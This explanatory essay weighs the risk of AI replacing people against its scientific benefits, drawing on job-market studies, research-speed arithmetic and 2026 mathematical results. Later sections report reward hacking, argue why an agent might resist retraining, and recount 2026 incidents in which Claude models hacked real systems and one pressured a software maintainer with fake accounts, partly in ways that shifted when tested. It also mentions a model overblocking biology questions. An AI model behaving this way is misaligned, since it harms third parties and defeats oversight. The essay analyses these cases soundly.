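# Weighing the risk that machines replace people against the scientific benefits of advanced computing

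## What human replacement and research gains mean here

Companies that build general-purpose AI, which people can use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it, promise that it will cure diseases. Many people fear that the same AI will make them unnecessary. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that it would be possible to "cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) cites his forecast alongside a similar one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 US adults in May what uses of AI the companies were trying to encourage, 78% said yes to replacing human workers and 71% said yes to scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have said yes to both.

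Vague terms make it harder to weigh the risk of human replacement against the benefits to research. People use "replacement" for both job loss and human extinction, and "curing cancer" for anything from sharper mammograms to eliminating the disease.

### Four kinds of advanced computing

Advanced computing means large-scale computation used for research, and it comes in four kinds that differ a good deal in what they could replace.

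A simulation works out what follows from equations that scientists already trust. In weather forecasting, for example, a supercomputer uses equations that describe the atmosphere to calculate how it will change over time. Biologists have no such equations for the human body, as Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* notes, so nobody can yet simulate a patient the way a forecaster simulates a storm.

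A specialised model is an AI model built for one kind of problem, and it learns from examples instead of from known laws. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large, well-organised collection of structures that biologists had measured over decades.

General-purpose models are the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, says in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now explain what they want in plain English and let the AI do the rest.

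An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The OECD's *Accelerating science could be the most valuable use of AI* describes a robot chemist at the University of Liverpool that chooses each experiment from almost 100 million possibilities, based on the result of the last, and works for days, stopping only to charge its batteries. That robot does only chemistry, whereas the agents that worry people run on general-purpose models and can switch from chemistry to bookkeeping.

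Researchers and regulators often describe models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, written as a power of ten. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies six by the number of adjustable values in the model and by the number of word fragments it learns from. With 100 billion adjustable values and 10 trillion fragments, that gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years to get through them; ten thousand such chips, working without a hitch, would need a week. The measure is handy because developers can estimate it before training begins. It is a rough guide to what a model can do and no guide at all to its purpose. (A climate simulation can also consume a staggering amount of arithmetic, and no one fears that it will take their job.)

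What the promise to cure cancer means depends on the kind of computing behind it. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) distinguishes three versions. Hassabis means specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, that speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI retold the story of a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques to treat his dog's tumour. Amodei relies on models that train better models until one is capable enough to solve nearly everything. This last version leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all mental tasks. It also depends on a condition that headlines tend to omit. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's timeline of five to ten years starts only when what he calls powerful AI arrives, and he set aside the question of when that would be.

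### Four senses of replacement

Replacement means machines taking over roles that people held. One form is displacement, in which an employer gives a machine the job that a person used to do. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence because the economy, the state and culture no longer need their participation. A third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. The fourth is succession, in which machines inherit humanity's place, especially where people accept or welcome it.

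These outcomes can occur separately. A translator who loses her job can still vote, and a country could keep nearly everyone employed while letting software make its important decisions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signers include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, treats them as stages of a single "race to replace" that runs from creators and caregivers through most jobs and decision-making roles to humanity itself. Whether one stage leads to the next depends on the mechanism, such as competition between firms or a system escaping its operators' control. The distinction matters when weighing risks against benefits because only some of these outcomes are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Displacement by itself is not one, because a society can compensate people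 who lose their jobs, and if it fails to, it can correct that later. Succession without people's consent clearly could be one, and disempowerment and loss of control qualify if they are permanent.

### Three grades of research gain

Claims about what computing does for science need to be sorted similarly. The lowest grade is a result, such as a predicted protein shape, a proposed drug molecule or a written proof. The next is a checked result, which has passed a test by someone or something other than the system that produced it, such as an experiment or a program that verifies proofs. The highest is a result in use, which people rely on outside the laboratory, as when doctors prescribe a drug or farmers plan by a forecast.

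AlphaFold shows how far apart the grades can be. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body. Researchers working by hand had needed about fifty years to do half as much. Structural biologists already had the instruments to check the predictions. Yet Pierson, who admires the system, observes that it has not yet revolutionised drug development, and Transformer argues that even a perfect map of every protein would not bring scientists much closer to understanding why tumours spread.

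The grades don't always come in order, either. The dog's owner put a treatment to use with evidence from one animal and no trial. A gain in use can also come without a discovery. About a third of patients survive five years once breast cancer has spread, compared with nearly all of those whose cancer doctors catch while it is localised, so Demsas reckons that AI that only found tumours earlier would achieve much of what epidemiologists count as a cure. Results in use are the fair comparison when someone weighs the benefits of computing against lost livelihoods or worse, because a predicted protein shape has not yet healed anyone.

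By late 2026 AI could do a great deal of research in some fields and much less in others. In mathematics, AI systems were solving problems that had been open for decades, often with proofs that software could check line by line, and researchers in many fields left most of their programming to models. According to Pierson, progress was uneven because AI is strongest where it can generate endless data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened. Mathematics and coding largely offer those conditions, but cancer research has finite data, its experiments must wait for cells and patients to respond, and researchers may not experiment freely on sick people. In biology, models predicted structures and helped chemists design candidate drugs, and robots did the laboratory chores that are easy to automate, but no drug that its makers labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market when Transformer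 reviewed the field that summer. Amodei conceded at the time that the AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises".

### Four positions

Some people think the danger of replacement is reason enough for developers to stop. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The argument for stopping is that a cure delayed by twenty years can still arrive, though many patients will have died waiting, whereas people who lose control of their future may never regain it. The signers do not oppose all AI, and their preamble acknowledges that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Others go as far as relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up research on a technology they judge too dangerous, possibly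 without any condition for resuming it.

Pierson, whom Amodei once mentored, would control the pace of AI development. She has more to gain from a quick cure than most people do, because she carries a mutation that gives her a one in four chance of breast cancer by the age of 40, and surgeons have already removed her ovaries. But she wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if waiting lets people approach the new technology more carefully. She doubts that the cure is close, but her main reason is that AI's other effects are arriving faster than institutions can handle them. Much of the American public seems to hold a similar view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents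 in October thought it was moving too fast. Going slower gives people time to prepare for the danger that each advance to a more capable technology brings (step risk, or transition risk), but it also exposes them for longer to the danger that builds up while an existing technology is around (state risk).

The case for going ahead begins with people who are ill now. Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* presents the argument before disputing it: if superintelligence can cure cancer, then whoever slows it down is in effect letting people die. There is also an economic argument. According to the OECD, theory suggests that growth from more productive research lasts longer than growth from automating production, so a society that held back research computing to protect jobs might be giving up the longer-lasting growth. A person can take this position and still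 believe that replacement is a real possibility, as long as they think the expected benefits are larger.

Some people call the fear of replacement a distraction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that "science fiction" should not shape policy, and that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI at Meta, argues similarly in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that AI is "just another set of tools" and that old jobs will give way to new ones as they did before. He also advises people to ignore chief executives, who have products to sell, and this applies to Huang as well as to the executives who warn of doom. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real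 problems*, objects instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. He is just as scornful of the promise to end all disease.

### What the positions disagree about

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that making today's language models larger won't achieve it. If he is right, succession and the more dramatic kinds of lost control are less likely. Displacement remains a risk because employers can cut jobs without superintelligence. LeCun's remark in May 2026 that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning" is harder to maintain after the mathematical results of the following months.

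People can disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe and still agree on what to do, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of the risk cutoff. This cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still has a better expected outcome than stopping. If it is 2%, someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both want to stop.

The cutoff depends partly on the size of the gains. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Huffington quotes, sees no precedent for new drugs changing everything within five or ten years. The gains in dispute are only the difference between the cures that come with fast development and those that would come anyway, which is smaller than either side suggests. Pierson thinks scientists haven't yet made full use of the AI they already have, which would shrink the difference further.

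The comparison also depends on what counts as a loss. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, grants that replacement would be an "absolute disaster" for the eight billion people now alive, but denies that it would be an astronomical one, because intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, so it gives great weight to both cures for living patients and harm to them. An impersonal view counts the lives of all possible future people, including those whose existence depends on our choice. On that view, extinction can be vastly worse than eight billion deaths, unless machine successors would make up for the loss.

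People would disagree much less if science could have the gains without the danger. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post about the cures lost to delay, argues that it can, because curing cancer does not require general AI. That leaves a middle ground between all-out development and a full stop. The signers of the superintelligence statement assume something similar when they welcome tools but oppose superintelligence. The assumption looks reasonable for specialised models, but the gains and dangers are harder to separate in a general-purpose model, as Pierson's account of Anthropic's Fable 5 suggests. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to make bioweapons, so it at first blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions. This left it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors.

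Every position except going ahead needs rules that work. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but in the May CBS News poll, 67% thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI. Huang suspects some companies of wanting regulation that favours them. A prohibition requires the most from governments, because a single country that ignores it could undo it. So someone who fears replacement as much as any signer of the statement may still argue for speed if they expect rivals to cheat.

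## How machines could replace people

The evidence is stronger for some kinds of replacement than for others. Economists can study displacement in payroll records that cover millions of workers. The case for gradual disempowerment rests on history and on reasoning about incentives. The case for loss of control rests on a theoretical argument and, since the summer of 2026, on incidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems. Succession could follow from any of these three, or happen because people welcomed it.

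### Tasks, prices and jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. Workers lose those tasks, but the machine also makes the product cheaper. Customers then buy more of it, which creates more work in the tasks that people still do. New tasks can also appear, such as checking the machine's output.

Suppose a translation agency handles 200 documents a week and each takes ten hours, so it needs 50 translators working 40 hours each. Software then does the work that took six of those ten hours. If orders stay the same, the remaining work takes 800 hours a week, or 20 translators. But somebody has to check the software's work, and if that takes an hour per document, the agency needs 25. If translators earn $30 an hour and the software costs $30 per document, the cost of a translation falls from $300 to $180.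 If the agency passes on the saving and orders grow by 60%, it needs 40 translators. If orders double, it needs all 50 again.

The number of jobs that disappear depends heavily on how much more customers buy when the price falls, not only on the share of tasks that a machine takes. In this example, orders have to grow by roughly 1.4% for every 1% fall in price to keep employment steady.

All of this assumes that people have some tasks left. If the software did all ten hours and the checking too, translators would not be rehired however many orders came in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple model of an economy in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks to zero. Wages in the model rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence that workers are safe. The usual explanation is that machines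 make the remaining human work more valuable, until too many workers are competing for too few tasks.

In the past, new tasks kept people employed because each machine could do only a narrow range of work. A calculator did arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sum to do. A general-purpose model could learn a new task about as soon as a person could, and the new tasks would then go to machines as well.

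### What has happened to employment so far

Forecasts of AI's effect on work differ widely. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) contrast two from 2025. Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

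The study that worries people most, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), is about young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. First published in August 2025, it now extends to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks, then compare employment growth in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

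Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 89 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They would have 110 if they had grown as fast as the other groups, so the shortfall is 19%. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

The 19% gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young workers, and it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%. Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by 6%.

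The details fit the task model fairly well. The losses fell mainly on occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them. Where people use it more as a collaborator, employment was flat or rising. Young workers also did worse in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, which language models are trained on, while experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on practice. Base pay hardly changed, perhaps because wages adjust slowly. Another possible explanation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues take from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, is that automating the easy parts of a job can raise the pay of those who remain, while automating the expert parts can lower it.

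But the link to AI is less certain than the headline number. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may be hurting young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

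Timing is another difficulty. During the pandemic, exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by the middle of 2020, and they have lost about 30 points since. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 or so took these occupations below their relative position before the boom.

The pattern is also much fainter in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), traces the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration. The researchers present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

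Humlum and Vestergaard tested more directly whether people and workplaces that adopted chatbots fared differently from similar ones that did not. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They found no effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations were losing ground in Denmark too, but no faster in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in those that didn't. This is the best evidence against attributing the American pattern to AI.

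They also found new tasks of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, about 17% of users had taken on new work because of chatbots, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for using AI.

The Danish study also has limitations. It stops at the end of 2024, when workers mostly had chatbots and few had agents. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any harm that spreads from one group to the other. If a firm with AI takes customers from a firm without it, the second firm cuts jobs, and adoption looks harmless or even good for employment. An employer might also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later.

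Economists have found little damage across the whole economy. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found the mix of occupations broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The group's October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

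Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the summer of 2026, when some executives had expected trouble for new graduates. Graduate unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but it still revealed no significant increase. (A graduate who settles for work in a café counts as employed, so this test could miss a good deal of disappointment.)

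These findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a real hiring slump among them would barely show in national totals. At most, the data support the conclusion that entry-level hiring has begun to slow in some occupations, with AI as one of several plausible causes. They provide very little evidence about an economy in which machines can do most tasks in most jobs, because no such economy has existed.

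### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues are less concerned with unemployment than with the influence people lose when nobody needs their work. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

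People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work instead of people, companies would have less reason to supply what people want. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival. Copying an AI system also takes far less time than training an expert. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which makes the machines more necessary.

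In the mild version of this future, people grow richer through investments or state payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy appears to be booming.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They cite as a warning the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. Police officers and soldiers can also check rulers' power by refusing orders or standing aside during an uprising, and replacing them with automated forces would remove that check.

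Rentier states are real evidence, but they don't establish a general political rule. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while citizens are still powerful can survive after some of the need that produced them is gone.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it harmed everyone it reached. Kulveit and colleagues cite a small, mostly harmless precedent. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. People then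 found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

The economy, the state and culture influence one another whether or not this serves people, so the state may fail to restrain the economy, and culture may fail to restrain either. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape legislation and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with far more money. Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

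### Who would end up with the power?

The strongest objection is that people would still own things. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. They could have AI invest for them, and if AI systems came to earn money themselves, governments could tax it. On this view the likely result is extreme inequality, with a small group of owners and officials holding nearly all the power. People who own little may find this not much better than AI holding power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

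Ownership is also only as secure as the state that enforces it. People with no marketable skills could not fall back on wages if their savings disappeared, as workers can. Legal ownership doesn't guarantee control either. Britain's tax office, for example, collects revenue in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends it. The analogy is imperfect because English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a quiet, gradual loss of control.

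The same post argues that people with money would still decide which culture succeeds, because they would pay for it. But culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces nearly all of it also has some power over demand.

It is harder to explain how presidents and chief executives would lose power. They are few, they would have AI advisers to warn them, and they have strong reason to cooperate if the alternative is their own irrelevance. The post's author guesses that a future in which AI systems reliably do what people intend but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people intend. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors says he thinks this depends on whether problems of cooperation get easier or harder to solve as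 everyone gets smarter together. He imagines an arms race in which every side has a brilliant AI diplomat. Nobody yet knows whether the diplomats would negotiate a settlement or find cleverer ways to threaten one another.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out politics. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people organise against technologies that threaten them, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail. That makes a smooth decline less likely, though Jedlička thinks the conflict over AI's arrival could itself be among the worst disruptions. Strikes and tax revolts work only while somebody needs the strikers and the taxpayers, so resistance would be strongest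 early on, before most people felt the harm.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work can wait because a slow danger should leave time to respond. But a process that is gradual compared with a sudden takeover can still move faster than a legislature can respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

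On balance, gradual disempowerment is a more convincing account of how most people could lose influence to a few than of how everyone could lose it to machines. Losing it to machines seems to require AI systems that don't fully do what their owners want.

### Why a capable system might resist correction

Developers train an AI model by rewarding behaviour, not by writing in a goal as a programmer writes a rule, and the model can earn the reward for reasons they didn't intend. If they reward it when its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or only to pass the tests. The two can look identical until the model finds a way to pass without writing good code.

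Suppose a capable agent has learned the wrong goal and its developers decide to retrain it. Whatever its current goal is, the agent is less likely to achieve it once the developers give it a different one. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the retraining, even if it doesn't fear death or hate people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2008, adding that more resources are also useful for nearly any goal.

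Good behaviour from a weak AI system is limited evidence of how a stronger one would behave, so the danger could remain hidden. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10% of its goal if it accepts correction, all of it if it resists successfully, and none of it if it resists and fails. It would then expect to achieve more by resisting whenever its chance of success is above 10%. A weak agent with a 2% chance would cooperate, while a stronger one with the same goal and a 50% chance would resist.

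The argument applies only to systems that plan towards some lasting outcome. A model that answers one question and stops has little to protect. Developers can also train models to accept correction, and models that have learned from human writing can identify what people would object to. They may still do those things, however, and testers found some evidence of this in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

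Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

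During a July test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how staff later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when staff asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

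That last result matters most for the argument about control. It undermines the hope that a model will behave well once it understands what people would object to. (The model may not have believed that the person was real, but that is hardly reassuring in a system that can reach the internet.)

However, the incidents fall well short of the theoretical danger. The models broke into computers to finish tasks that testers had given them, which differs from resisting retraining to protect goals of their own. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, and people could still stop the models and examine what had gone wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their output more often stated that they were being tested, so they may not behave the same way outside a test.

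### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), he writes that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he calls for a pause in AI development. He says he is "not claiming precision". His estimate reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain open, and he doubts that anyone will settle them before it is too late to change course.

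Other researchers have given much lower numbers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Some respondents were asked a narrower question, about the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Since a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, the higher figure must be due to the question's wording or to chance.

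Numbers like these are weak evidence. Nobody can calculate them from past cases, because there is no record of a species building a smarter successor. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinction either. The estimates are also extremely sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn, someone who gives each a 90% chance arrives at 59% overall, while someone who gives each a 60% chance arrives at 8%, even if they agree on most of the facts.

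Experts may also be biased, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, and people who think it is harmless are more likely to keep building it. The estimates are still useful because they show that many people who understand the technology do not regard catastrophe as a remote possibility.

Irving's estimate covers only futures in which everyone dies. It excludes a future in which people live on in comfort under institutions they can no longer influence, which Kulveit and colleagues would call an existential catastrophe.

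## How computing power speeds research and what limits it

People consider taking these risks because they expect the same computing to bring discoveries. How soon those discoveries come depends heavily on how long it takes to check the machine's results.

### Generating, predicting and checking

Computers can generate candidates, such as possible proofs or drug molecules, and predict which will work, so researchers don't have to test the rest. In some fields, they can also check the result.

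Computing power speeds research most when candidate solutions are quick and easy to check. Suppose a program generates candidates and only one in 100,000 is any good. If software can check one per second, a single computer can check all 100,000 in about 28 hours, so it hardly matters that nearly all of them are wrong. But if checking a candidate means giving a drug to several hundred people and waiting two years, a program with that success rate is unusable. Researchers then need a model that can predict which handful of candidates are worth testing. A model learns to do this from records of how earlier candidates turned out, but for much of biology nobody has those records.

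In a debate with Demsas about cancer, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that language models are good at tasks whose results someone can verify, and that curing cancer is full of tasks whose results nobody can verify. This is slightly too strong, because a clinical trial does verify a cancer drug, but slowly, at great expense and for one group of patients at a time.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

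Checking is easiest in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a mathematician who doesn't trust the author can still trust the proof. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but this usually takes much less reading than the proof itself.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the puzzle 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions, each about three true-or-false variables, and looks for values that meet all of them. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but finding one seems hard, because 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Computer scientists already had methods faster than trying every combination, but the hypothesis was that any method's running time must still grow exponentially with the number of variables.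 *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026), reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

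A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether a certain kind of transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. (The transformation is a bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space, and the smaller part has to be more than a single point.) The paper gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

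These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. Their practical benefits are less certain. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis means that a faster method exists for large enough puzzles, but it will not necessarily make anyone's scheduling software faster. The refutation also undermined many earlier results that relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard.

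### What AlphaFold changed

Predicting protein structures is about as close as biology comes to these conditions, since AlphaFold had clean examples to learn from and biologists could check its answers. Before AlphaFold, according to Transformer, a doctoral student could spend most of their twenties imaging a handful of proteins.

The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that laboratories would have needed 300 billion hours of work to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, which makes roughly 1,500 hours per structure. But no one would have spent that long on every protein, so the estimate is a much better measure of the work needed to match AlphaFold than of the value of its predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that experiments provide details AlphaFold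 does not, including some that matter for how a drug attaches to a protein.

AlphaFold's effect on later research is harder to measure. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) compares 1,247 AlphaFold-related papers with a control group. The number of such papers began to rise sharply around September 2021, more than a year after DeepMind published the first version in *Nature*. After 2020, the AlphaFold group averaged 0.088 computer science collaborators and the control group 0.025, with no significant difference for other disciplines. The relative gap is large, but both averages are very small. Teams that already included a computer scientist may also have adopted the tool sooner. The study measures collaboration and does not show whether researchers discovered more.

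### The bottleneck formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a job gets when extra processors can help with only part of it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does half the work of a 100-week project 100 times faster, that half takes half a week instead of 50 weeks. The other half still takes 50 weeks, so the whole project takes 50.5 weeks and is only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project takes 10.9 weeks and is about nine times as fast.

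| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If machines speed up a share p of the work, the total speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast they become. *The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes that a person has to think through the new part of a problem, so adding agents doesn't speed up that part. That assumption was reasonable when the paper appeared in March 2026, but the autumn proofs make it look doubtful. Waiting for results is a more lasting limit, because cells take days to grow and measuring five-year survival takes five years.

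In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate how much AI could speed up research. They divide biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, of which only running experiments is physical. After reviewing published results, they conclude that the AI available at the time could make research about twice as fast. Future systems might do the thinking up to 100 times faster and the physical work up to 25 times faster. With those maximum speedups, a project that was half thinking and half laboratory work would be 40 times as fast. But if a tenth of the project's original time were unavoidable waiting, it would be only about eight times as fast.

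The evidence behind the high estimates is uneven. One AI system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. In the laboratory, a robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. An AI-guided protein engineering project took six months, compared with the usual six to twelve, partly because its materials had to travel by post. The people who ran it thought continuous operation could cut this to a week or two. Hebenstreit and colleagues also consulted a small panel of eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. All eight expected the time scientists need to adopt new tools to be a critical bottleneck.

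### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats research as a fixed list of steps, but machines can change which steps are needed. AlphaFold, for example, made imaging proteins unnecessary for many purposes rather than speeding it up. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left such changes out because they are hard to predict, so even their high estimates could be too low.

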